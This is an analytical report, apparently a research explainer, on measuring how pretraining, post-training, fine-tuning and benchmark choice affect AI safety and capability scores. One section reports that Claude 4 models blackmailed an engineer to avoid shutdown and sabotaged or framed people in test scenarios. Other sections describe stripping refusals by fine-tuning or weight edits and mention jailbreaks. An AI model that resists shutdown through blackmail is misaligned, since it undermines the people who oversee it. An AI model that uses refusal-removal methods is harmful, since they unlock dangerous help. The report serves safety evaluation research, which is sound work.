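Closed-weight models are even harder to include. The 61 models in the train-before-test study all have open weights, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some commercial providers don't make fine-tuning easy, for which they blame the providers. A partial comparison is possible when a developer sells fine-tuning, but outsiders can't check that the service changes a model in the same way as their own LoRA run. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared open models with the closed GPT-4o-mini after fine-tuning on Alpaca, one of the instruction datasets that Cao and colleagues also used. GPT-4o-mini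 refused more often, but its answers, like those of the open models, could become more toxic after fine-tuning.

Training only the open models would introduce a new bias. Suppose an open model scores 50 on a hacking test as released and 65 after further training, while a closed model scores 60 as released and would score 70 after the same training. The closed model leads by 10 points as released and would lead by 5 if both were trained. If the tester can train only the open model, the open model appears to lead by 5.

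## What do experiments that change only the base or only the post-training show?

Giving every model the same extra training can't show how much each developer's original post-training contributed, because that post-training is still in place underneath. A more direct method is to build a grid, in which researchers combine each of several base models with each of several post-training recipes and test all the resulting models in the same way. In the earlier notation, they measure $Y(b, p, s)$ for every combination of base $b$ and post-training $p$, with $s$ fixed.

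The smallest grid combines two base models with two post-training recipes. In this invented example, each score is the share of harmful requests that the finished model carries out.

| | Recipe P | Recipe Q | Effect of switching from P to Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base A | 30% | 10% | −20 points |
| Base B | 20% | 35% | +15 points |

Recipe Q makes base A safer and base B more dangerous. The interaction measures how much the recipe's effect depends on the base:

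$$\big[Y(B,Q) - Y(B,P)\big] - \big[Y(A,Q) - Y(A,P)\big] = 15 - (-20) = 35$$

If the interaction were zero, switching recipes would change the rate by the same amount on both bases, and one recipe could be called safer. Here Q lowers the rate by 2.5 points on average, but neither base's rate changes by that amount. If one company releases A with P and another releases B with Q, a ranking would list their rates as 30% and 35%, but it can't show that each company would have had a lower rate with the other's recipe.

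An interaction is harder to measure than a single effect because it combines four scores rather than two. If chance gives each score a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard deviation is about 7 points for the effect of a recipe on one base and 10 points for the interaction. Repeated runs are therefore important. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* trained 150 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from two starting models and two datasets. The effect on safety varied with the model, the dataset, the length of training and the random seed.

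### A complete grid for cognitive biases

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested every combination of two base models and two instruction datasets, though for cognitive biases rather than safety. An example is the framing effect, where a model prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each dataset, with three random seeds per combination, and measured 32 biases.

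Models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are more distinct, was 0.104 for grouping by base and 0.028 for grouping by dataset. Only the first was distinguishable from chance. An analysis of individual scenarios gave 0.066 for base and 0.034 for dataset, both statistically significant. All these scores are low, so neither grouping separates the models clearly. Grouping by base also worked better among versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fully fine-tuned.

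The two main bases differ in size, architecture and pretraining data, so the grid can't show which difference mattered. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA and cut one dataset from 15 million examples to 350,000. The result may not apply to refusals, because developers train models directly to refuse, while these instruction datasets were not designed to change cognitive biases.

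### The same safety data on different models

Two studies each applied one post-training recipe to several models, and their results differed. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) compared a filtered set of instruction data with the unfiltered set on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Attacks succeeded less often with the filtered data on all four models.

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained three chat models on refusals produced by another model. In a preliminary experiment without the borderline refusals, jailbreak success rose by 6.98 points for Gemma-2-2B but fell by 1.71 for Qwen3-8B and 6.67 for Llama-3-8B. As in the invented table, the same recipe helped some models and harmed another. But the three models already had different post-training, and Gemma-2-2B is much smaller than the other two.

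*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) removed some of these differences by using three models built from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. That model had already learned to follow instructions, so it was not strictly a base model. Three groups had then trained it to reason, each with its own data. Huang and colleagues trained each version on 1,000 safety examples, either short direct refusals or SafeChain, a dataset of refusals with long reasoning. The table shows the share of 1,000 harmful questions that got harmful answers. The original Qwen model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of them.

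| Reasoning version | Before safety training | After direct refusals | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

Reasoning training made all three versions more harmful than the original, but by very different amounts. Safety training with SafeChain then halved the harmfulness rate for s1.1 but made no real difference to LIMO. s1.1 was more harmful than the DeepSeek version before this safety training and less harmful after it. The same reversal happened with direct refusals.

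A larger DeepSeek model wrote SafeChain's examples, so they may have taught the smaller DeepSeek version little that was new, which could explain their small effect on it. The near-zero scores for direct refusals need more caution because the refusal training examples and the test questions both came from BeaverTails, although the test questions were new to the models. Training on the refusals also cut s1.1's accuracy on difficult science questions from 58.6% to 35.4%, below the original Qwen model's 40.4%. Huang and colleagues report one result per combination, so the table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

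### Following one base through its training stages

When a developer publishes a model from every stage of training, outsiders can see at which stage its safety changed. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve versions of OLMo 3 7B, all from one base. The Instruct branch became an ordinary chat model, and the Think branch became a reasoning model. Each branch went through supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better of two answers, and finally reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got unsafe final answers, as judged by a Claude model.

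| Version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Most of the safety improvement over the base came from supervised fine-tuning, the first stage. DPO then made both branches less safe, and neither final model was as safe as Instruct had been after supervised fine-tuning. Think was already less safe than Instruct after that first stage, so the later reinforcement learning did not create the gap between them. Because the branches used different data and objectives throughout, the gap can't be attributed to reasoning training alone.

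The choice of test affects which stage looks safest. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, the Think model resisted 23.4% of harmful jailbreak prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 27.5% after DPO and 39.0% at the end of post-training. Resistance to these disguised requests improved at the same stage where Latif and colleagues found more unsafe answers to ordinary requests.

Other versions of OLMo 3 were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% after training on instruction following to 55.7% after training on general tasks. The 55.7% rate is higher than the base model's 39.0%, perhaps because the training made the model better at answering questions without teaching it to refuse.

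Reasoning can also affect safety without any change in training. Qwen3 models have a setting that turns visible reasoning on or off, and Latif and colleagues tested four sizes both ways. Turning it on raised the rate of unsafe answers at every size. The rate rose from 31.7% to 40.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 18.3% to 20.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model, though the second increase was not quite statistically significant. Some of the gap between OLMo's branches could therefore come from reasoning during the test rather than from the changes training made to the weights.

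*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) compared many models before and after further training. Supervised fine-tuning made them substantially more harmful, while reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers made almost no difference. The evidence for the second finding is high p-values, which mean only that the study detected no change. There could still be a small effect, and the average could be near zero because some models became more harmful and others less.

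### What transfers in *Teaching Claude Why*

Developers can run similar experiments on closed models. In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to prevent this, mostly by further training Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or their base models. Its main measure averaged results across three scenarios in which an agent could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

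Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases. Kutasov and colleagues first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, and the rate fell only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and it fell to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

A dataset that looked much less like the test worked just as well with one twenty-eighth as much text. In its conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the model never has to choose an action itself. Answer quality mattered a great deal. The misalignment rate was 19% when Claude did not rewrite each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

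The advice data also improved behavior on a broader automated assessment, but training on scenarios like the test did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had received the second kind of training, and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Two models can therefore get the same score on a safety test even if one developer taught general principles and the other taught something close to the test.

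Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem arose because Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chat, so in situations it didn't cover, the model tended to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. As evidence, they found that Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a sabotage scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. They also trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs before giving it ordinary chat training. With a large set of these documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a Haiku-class model, the benefit of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

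The datasets in these experiments often differed in size as well as content, but repeating some of the comparisons with 8,000 conversations per dataset gave similar results. The experiments show how changes in training affect Anthropic's models. They don't apply Anthropic's training recipes to other companies' base models, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other base models might respond differently.

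### Changing what the base learns

To change only pretraining, researchers usually have to train several models from scratch. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For others, they flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strongest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A weaker filter used a classifier in the last phase of training to keep the flagged documents that were harmless.

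The main test was WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice biosecurity part of WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so they made two harder versions. One left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other hid the options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering caused no noticeable loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

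The study also includes a small experiment that tests filtering and circuit breaking separately and together. Circuit breaking is a form of post-training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. Either method reduced dangerous knowledge when the model had to answer from memory. But when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, models with only filtering answered well, and only circuit breaking prevented this. A tester who gave the models a search tool could therefore miss most of the benefit of filtering.

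These models had no instruction tuning, so the study doesn't show how normal chat training would change the effect of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues trained only until the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original WMDP-Bio, so all of the models are well behind other open models of their size. The questions also measure knowledge related to a threat, not the ability to carry one out. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harm, which a model can pick up from many kinds of text.

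In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied such a tendency in models that all received the same post-training. They compared the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* with three new ones: one trained without most discussion of AI, one with added documents about AIs behaving badly, and one with added documents about AIs behaving well. The additions made up about 1% of the training data. The models then chose between a good and a bad action in 4,174 short scenarios. Tice and colleagues wrote the added documents about one group of scenarios, so they kept a second group that the documents did not cover. All the models' training included multiple-choice questions, so unfamiliarity with the format is unlikely to explain the differences. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action.

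| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Without most AI discussion | 31% | 22% |
| Added bad behavior | 51% | 40% |
| Added good behavior | 9% | 6% |

The models still differed after identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model chose the bad action in 34% of the first group of questions, compared with 9% for the model that had read about good behavior. The model that had read about bad behavior was the worst of the four as a base model but did better than the unfiltered one after post-training, so a ranking of the base models would have predicted the wrong order for these two. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may have made that behavior easier for post-training to target.

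Each variant had only one pretraining run, so chance differences between runs could explain some of the smaller gaps. The order of the training data also varied, and the models trained on good behavior scored 2 to 4 points lower on general capability.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found that a difference in pretraining can stay hidden until a late stage of post-training. They split one partly trained OLMo-2-1B model into six branches and gave each a different kind of text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. After the same supervised fine-tuning, all six scored within about a point of each other on refusal, instruction following and capability. During identical DPO, which did not target safety, the refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the branch given ordinary web text and by 24.0 points in the branch given harmful scenarios with safety critiques.

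In a second experiment, reinforcement learning on simple arithmetic lowered the two branches' refusal rates by 16.9 and 6.1 points. Training on checkable answers can therefore weaken refusals, even though the average result in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* was reassuring. The branch trained on safety text also refused more harmless requests.

### From small open models to frontier systems

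Lu and colleagues also tested whether the effect would hold after longer pretraining. With the same 500 million tokens of final text, the advantage in retained refusals fell from 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens of pretraining to 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, was trained on 15 trillion. Adding the same amount of safety text to a model like that would probably have little effect, although a larger amount might still work.

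Tice and colleagues found more encouraging results. When they added documents about good behavior only at the very end, the model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when such documents appeared throughout. The late documents made up about 0.09% of all the training text. At a similar proportion, Lu and colleagues found a clear effect when the model was early in pretraining, but only a weak and uncertain one after 504 billion tokens. However, the two studies measured different behavior, and Tice and colleagues wrote their documents about the test scenarios.

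These results are hard to apply to frontier models, and not only because the models studied were small. The post-training in *Alignment Pretraining* included no reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily, and the models were too weak to test as agents. *Teaching Claude Why* provides evidence closer to the frontier. Anthropic has used the paper's methods on every production model since Opus 4.5 and reports improvements, but other parts of the training changed at the same time, and Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale. The small-model studies therefore show that both pretraining and post-training can affect safety and that their effects can interact, but they don't show how much to adjust a much larger model's score.

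For closed models, only the developers can vary the base and the post-training separately. An outsider would need the base model, but paid fine-tuning normally starts from a model that has already been post-trained. The outsider would also need the post-training recipe, including its data, reward rules and order of stages. Changing pretraining is even harder. Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours, and a frontier model would take far more. Statistical control for the base, described earlier, can't replace these experiments when each closed base has only one known model built from it.

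Two developers who agreed to exchange bases and recipes would still have to decide what counts as the same recipe. As with train-before-test, the best learning rate can differ between bases, and examples written by one company's model may teach another company's model more than they teach its own. The developers could run each recipe unchanged on the new base, then again with its settings tuned for that base. The first run would show the effect of copying the recipe, and the second would come closer to showing what the recipe can achieve.

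## How should an open model be compared when its users can retrain it?

An open-weight model can pose a high risk even if its released version rarely complies with harmful requests, because someone may retrain it before using it to do harm. OpenAI accepts this in the gpt-oss model card and argues that tests of open-weight models should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify them, including fine-tuning.

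A fair comparison of risk after modification uses the worst form of each model that its users could obtain. Let $W(m, R)$ be the highest score that someone with resources $R$ (money, skill, data and time) could get from model $m$, whether by retraining open weights or by attacking a closed service. Nobody can observe $W$ directly, because any attempt to modify a model gives only a lower bound on $W$.

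### Removing refusals from Llama and Qwen

The Safety Gap Toolkit, which Dombrowski and colleagues published in July 2025, measures how much of a model's apparent safety disappears with its refusals. It multiplies $A$, the model's accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, by $C$, its compliance rate on a new set of 1,111 requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The safety gap is the change in this product:

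$$\text{gap} = A_{\text{after}}\,C_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}\,C_{\text{before}}$$

To keep refusals out of $A$, the toolkit checks which answer letter has the highest probability, even if the model would have declined to answer.

Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals in two ways, by briefly training further on examples of compliance and by editing the weights directly. The table gives the product of their published accuracy and compliance figures for biology.

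| Model | As released | After further training | After editing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.03 | 0.68 | No result |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.38 | 0.23 | No result |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
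| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

As released, Llama 8B looks far safer than Qwen 7B. After the weight edit, both score 0.73, so nearly all of the original difference came from refusals. After further training, Qwen scores 0.74 and Llama 0.53. An attacker can choose whichever method works better on each model, so a worst-case comparison should use each model's higher score. Those scores are about equal, at 0.74 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama.

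Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models get larger. When the models are trained further, the gap rises from 0.32 for the smallest Llama model to 0.65 for the largest, but it dips from 0.53 at 8 billion parameters to 0.49 at 70 billion because the released 70B model already complied with 18% of the biology requests. A small gap can therefore mean that the released model refuses too little, rather than that its refusals are hard to remove. The smallest Qwen model has a negative gap because the training made it comply less often. The level after modification is more useful than the gap for comparing models.

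Some of the widening also occurs because further training removed refusals more completely from the largest Llama model than from the smallest. Accuracy rises by a factor of 1.5 between the two models, from 57% to 85%, while the product after further training doubles.

As in Cao and colleagues' experiments, harmless training could also weaken refusals. Training Llama 8B only on safe responses raised its compliance with the biology requests from 0% to 86%. Someone who adapts a model for ordinary work and publishes the result could unknowingly give attackers a permissive version.

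### Harmless questions as a stand-in

The study covers only two model families, and neither had safeguards designed to survive tampering. Dombrowski and colleagues also describe their product as a proxy. A direct measure would need realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, which would be hazardous to publish, so they use WMDP's mostly harmless questions instead. If models are worse at answering dangerous questions than WMDP's, the product overstates the danger.

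WMDP's multiple-choice format adds to the problem. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions, so a fully compliant model with no knowledge of biology could score higher than the smallest Llama model did with either method. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* rates a virology troubleshooting test as substantially more informative than WMDP, partly because it tests practical knowledge that people usually pick up in the laboratory.

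The product also does not reflect damage to the model. Further training typically lowered the quality of Llama's answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while the weight edit made little difference. Two modified models with the same product could therefore differ in how much they would help an attacker.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

An attacker with more money can try to add skills to a model as well as remove its refusals. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at the company simulated such an attacker (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning system to make gpt-oss-120b as capable as they could in biology and, separately, in hacking. They did not release the resulting models.

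For biology, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* compared gpt-oss with three open models and with a helpful-only version of OpenAI's closed o3. The table lists the scores as percentages. The threat questions require long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The tacit knowledge test covers what people usually learn by working in the field. ProtocolQA tests whether a model can find errors in published laboratory procedures, and TroubleshootingBench does the same with unpublished ones.

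| Model | Tacit knowledge | Threat questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, original | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss, refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| The same, with web browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| The same, with browsing and biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
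| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| Helpful-only o3, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |

The original gpt-oss scored zero on the threat questions because it refused them, and 62.5% once it stopped refusing. On the other three tests, whose questions are harmless, removing refusals raised scores little or not at all. Browsing then added 8.4 points on tacit knowledge. The specialized biology training added less than 5 points on every test.

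The fully trained gpt-oss was still 11 points behind o3 on ProtocolQA and 6.5 behind on TroubleshootingBench. On tacit knowledge, o3 is about a point ahead in the paper's table, but gpt-oss is a point ahead in its text. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss was also below the threshold.

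Helpful-only o3 is a reasonable baseline for that threshold but a poor one for comparing what the public can obtain. Wallace and colleagues used it as an upper limit on what an attacker could get from o3 through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into innocuous-looking parts. The public never had this version, so if real attackers get less out of the released o3, the comparison makes gpt-oss look less dangerous relative to o3 than it is.

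The extra training barely improved hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing rarely found anything useful. Most failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early. According to OpenAI, the version trained for hacking scored 3 percentage points below o3 on professional-level puzzles. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. These results are dated, because the open model Kimi K3 later succeeded on AISI's simulated network.

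### Added risk over existing open models

Attackers keep access to every earlier open model, so a new release adds risk to the extent that it improves on the best of them:

$$\Delta = W(\text{new}, R) - \max_j W(\text{old}_j, R)$$

Wallace and colleagues gave this quantity more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases. If the fully trained gpt-oss stands for the new model, and the best of the three open comparators on each test for the old ones, the table gives these estimates of added risk:

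| Version of gpt-oss | Tacit knowledge | Threat questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With browsing and biology training | +1.1 | −5.3 | +4.4 | +7.3 |
| Refusals removed, no browsing | −7.6 | −14.3 | −1.3 | +5.3 |

The comparison in the upper row is lopsided. DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 had no browsing and no adversarial fine-tuning, and the testers got past their refusals with jailbreaks and repeated sampling. Suppose the study missed $e$ points of the best old model's worst case and $u$ points of gpt-oss's. The estimate is then

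$$\hat{\Delta} = \Delta + e - u$$

Only gpt-oss received the training, so $e$ is probably larger than $u$, and the study probably overestimates the added risk. For OpenAI's decision to release the model, overestimating the risk is safer than underestimating it.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the other open models' worst case, and say they lacked the capacity to train every comparison model in the same way. They expected most differences in setup to favor gpt-oss, so they argue that a model that still beat it would have to be more capable. That argument is good when a comparison model scores higher, as two did on the threat questions, although those differences were within the margin of error.

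In the lower row, neither side has browsing or specialized training, and gpt-oss leads only on TroubleshootingBench. This comparison is more even but still imperfect, because the other models kept their refusal training and jailbreaks can make answers worse.

The argument from caution depends on $u$ being small. Wallace and colleagues list several changes that might have raised gpt-oss's scores further, including more training data, better scaffolds and more pretraining on biology, and note that some models may be easier to fine-tune than others. If gpt-oss had much more left to gain than its competitors, the estimate would be too low. That seems unlikely because the competitors received no such fine-tuning, but they did not measure it.

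OpenAI's estimates are cautious about gpt-oss but not about the other models. If browsing raised Kimi K2's tacit knowledge score by the same 8.4 points, it would reach 83%, above both the fully trained gpt-oss and the 80% consensus score of human experts. Ranking open models by danger from OpenAI's table would therefore probably place gpt-oss too high. For hacking, the study can't support even a rough ranking of open models, because the only other model it compared with gpt-oss was the closed model o3.

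Added risk also depends on when a model is released. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the study, and their scores strengthened the conclusion that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the frontier. Wallace and colleagues therefore warn developers to consider absolute risk too. Ten releases in a row that each score 3 points above the last would raise the level by 30 points, even though each one adds little.

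Models with equal scores can also differ in how easy they are to run. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, so even if a bigger open model already had the same capability, gpt-oss could make it available to some attackers who couldn't afford to run the bigger model.

### What the outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. None of the recommendations that OpenAI and METR describe publicly was to give the other open models the same fine-tuning. OpenAI had limited METR to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, which would have made it difficult for METR to recommend this.

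METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations and considers five of its six most urgent ones implemented. Its remaining concern is the threshold for High biological capability. OpenAI told METR that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how close either model is to those thresholds. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over its statement. At OpenAI's request, it removed one reference to an earlier draft, but it says its conclusions did not change.

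OpenAI declined one recommendation about attackers who combine models. Such an attacker could use a strong closed model for every step it will help with and an open model for the steps the closed one refuses. The open model's added risk would then lie mostly in those refused steps. OpenAI replied that closed models had refused almost none of its harmless stand-in questions, so calculating this added risk would reveal little. The stand-in questions therefore can't measure how useful an open model would be where a closed one refuses.

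### How much to grant the attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialized data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. If renting one of Nvidia's H100 GPUs costs $2 an hour, $1 million buys 500,000 hours, about a quarter of what OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b. Dombrowski and colleagues used eight H100s, so a result from either study is weak evidence of what an attacker with the other's resources could do.

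An attacker may be able to build for free on retraining that someone else paid for. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the weights, a case that OpenAI's threat model excluded. The relevant retraining budget for a comparison may therefore be the largest that anyone is likely to spend before publishing the result.

OpenAI faced a milder version of this problem in October 2025, when it fine-tuned the gpt-oss models to classify content and released the new versions. It applied its earlier worst-case findings to them because the new training added no biology or cybersecurity data. That reasoning would not cover the start-up's model.

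A study that retrains several models can give each the same effort or the same budget. Equal effort means using the same training examples and taking the same care in choosing settings. The computing needed per example grows roughly in proportion to a model's size, so training Llama 405B on a given dataset takes about 50 times as much computing as training Llama 8B. With equal budgets, the larger model would get about a fiftieth as much training as the smaller one.

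The toolkit study mostly followed the equal-effort rule, using the same datasets for every model and choosing the learning rate separately for each. But Llama 405B was too large for the standard setup on eight GPUs, so Dombrowski and colleagues trained a compressed version with separate code. They also could not produce a good weight-edited version. That result is missing from the table because of the study's resources and tools, so its absence is not evidence that the model resists editing.

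Comparing models at equal effort is better for showing what they could do, while comparing them at equal cost is closer to the choice an attacker with limited funds faces. The two methods can rank models differently. Suppose a small model scores 50 on a dangerous-capability test after $1,000 of retraining and 52 after $1 million, while a large model scores 35 and 70 at the same budgets. The small model is more dangerous if an amateur retrains it, but the large one is more dangerous if a well-funded group does. Testing at several budgets would show where the ranking changes.

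In one side experiment, Wallace and colleagues used the same mix of data to train gpt-oss and the closed o4-mini to stop refusing. The two models then performed similarly in biology, although OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining. Only OpenAI could run this experiment, because outsiders don't have o4-mini's weights.

An equal-cost comparison would have to let the attacker spend as much on jailbreaking the closed model as on retraining the open one. FAR.AI's results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that jailbreaking can be cheap. But a closed model's developer can fix the weakness or ban the account, so the attacker may have to pay again, whereas a retrained open model keeps working as long as somebody has a copy.

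## Which published rankings changed, and what changed them?

Changing a test nearly always moves some scores, and when two models are close, chance alone can swap them. A claim that their order reversed therefore needs a stricter rule. Let $d$ be model A's score minus model B's, and let $s$ be the standard error of that difference. The order reverses between conditions 1 and 2 if

$$d_1 > 1.96\,s_1 \quad\text{and}\quad d_2 < -1.96\,s_2, \qquad s = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

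For the ranking to change, model A must clearly lead under one named condition and model B under the other. If A leads under both but by less under the second, the gap has only narrowed. If either difference is within its margin of error, the two models may be tied under that condition.

The results CAISI published in July 2026 contain one reversal in ranking that meets this rule and one that doesn't. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 6.1 points on SWE-Bench Verified (95% interval 1.5 to 10.7), but GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.8 by 17.3 points (8 to 27) on PortBench, where models rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The order of these two closed models therefore depends on the software test. On hacking tests, Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 16.5 points on ExploitBench and trailed it by 4.9 points on CTF-Archive Diamond. But the interval for the second difference runs from −3 to +13,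 so the two may be equally good at the CTF-Archive puzzles.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.6

A dispute arose in spring 2026 over how far the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the leading US models. CAISI (2026) tested it in April and put it about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5. CAISI read DeepSeek's own figures as placing it level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The table shows CAISI's scores in percent.

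| Test | Subject | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | V4 Pro's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Hacking | 46 | 32 | −14 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 79 | 74 | −5 |
| PortBench | Software | 60 | 44 | −16 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 72 | 74 | +2 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 91 | 90 | −1 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 63 | 46 | −17 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 92 | 97 | +5 |
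| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 95 | 96 | +1 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 94 | 96 | +2 |

V4 Pro leads on four tests, all by small margins, and trails on five. OTIS-AIME has only 30 problems, so its five-point lead there amounts to one and a half problems. Its two-point lead on FrontierScience is smaller than V4 Pro's standard error of 3.1. The three largest deficits are harder to attribute to chance.

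The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. Opus leads by about 5 points on average across all nine. Averaging the percentages with equal weight for each of the five subjects, as CAISI weights them, raises that lead to about 8 points, because hacking and abstract reasoning have only one test each and V4 Pro did badly on both. Without the three tests where it did worst, V4 Pro leads by less than a point, which is a tie. But putting V4 Pro clearly ahead would take odd weights. Mathematics would need almost 80% of the total just to bring the two models level, if the other four subjects shared the rest equally.

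### What a rating gap of 199 points means

CAISI doesn't average percentages. It uses the simplest form of item response theory, in which tasks differ in difficulty but all separate strong models from weak ones equally well. This gave Opus 4.6 a rating of 999 and V4 Pro a rating of 800. On CAISI's scale, 400 points correspond to ten times the odds of solving a task, so the ratio of their odds is

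$$10^{(999-800)/400} \approx 3.1$$

With CAISI's margins of 27 and 28 points, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 3.9.

An odds ratio of 3.1 means that if V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, Opus has a 76% chance. It does not mean that Opus solves three times as many tasks. The gap in average scores is smaller when a test mixes easy and hard tasks. If V4 Pro solves an easy task 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, Opus would solve them 97% and 26% of the time, so the averages would be 50% for V4 Pro and 61% for Opus. This helps explain how a threefold difference in odds can come from a table with no gap larger than 17 points.

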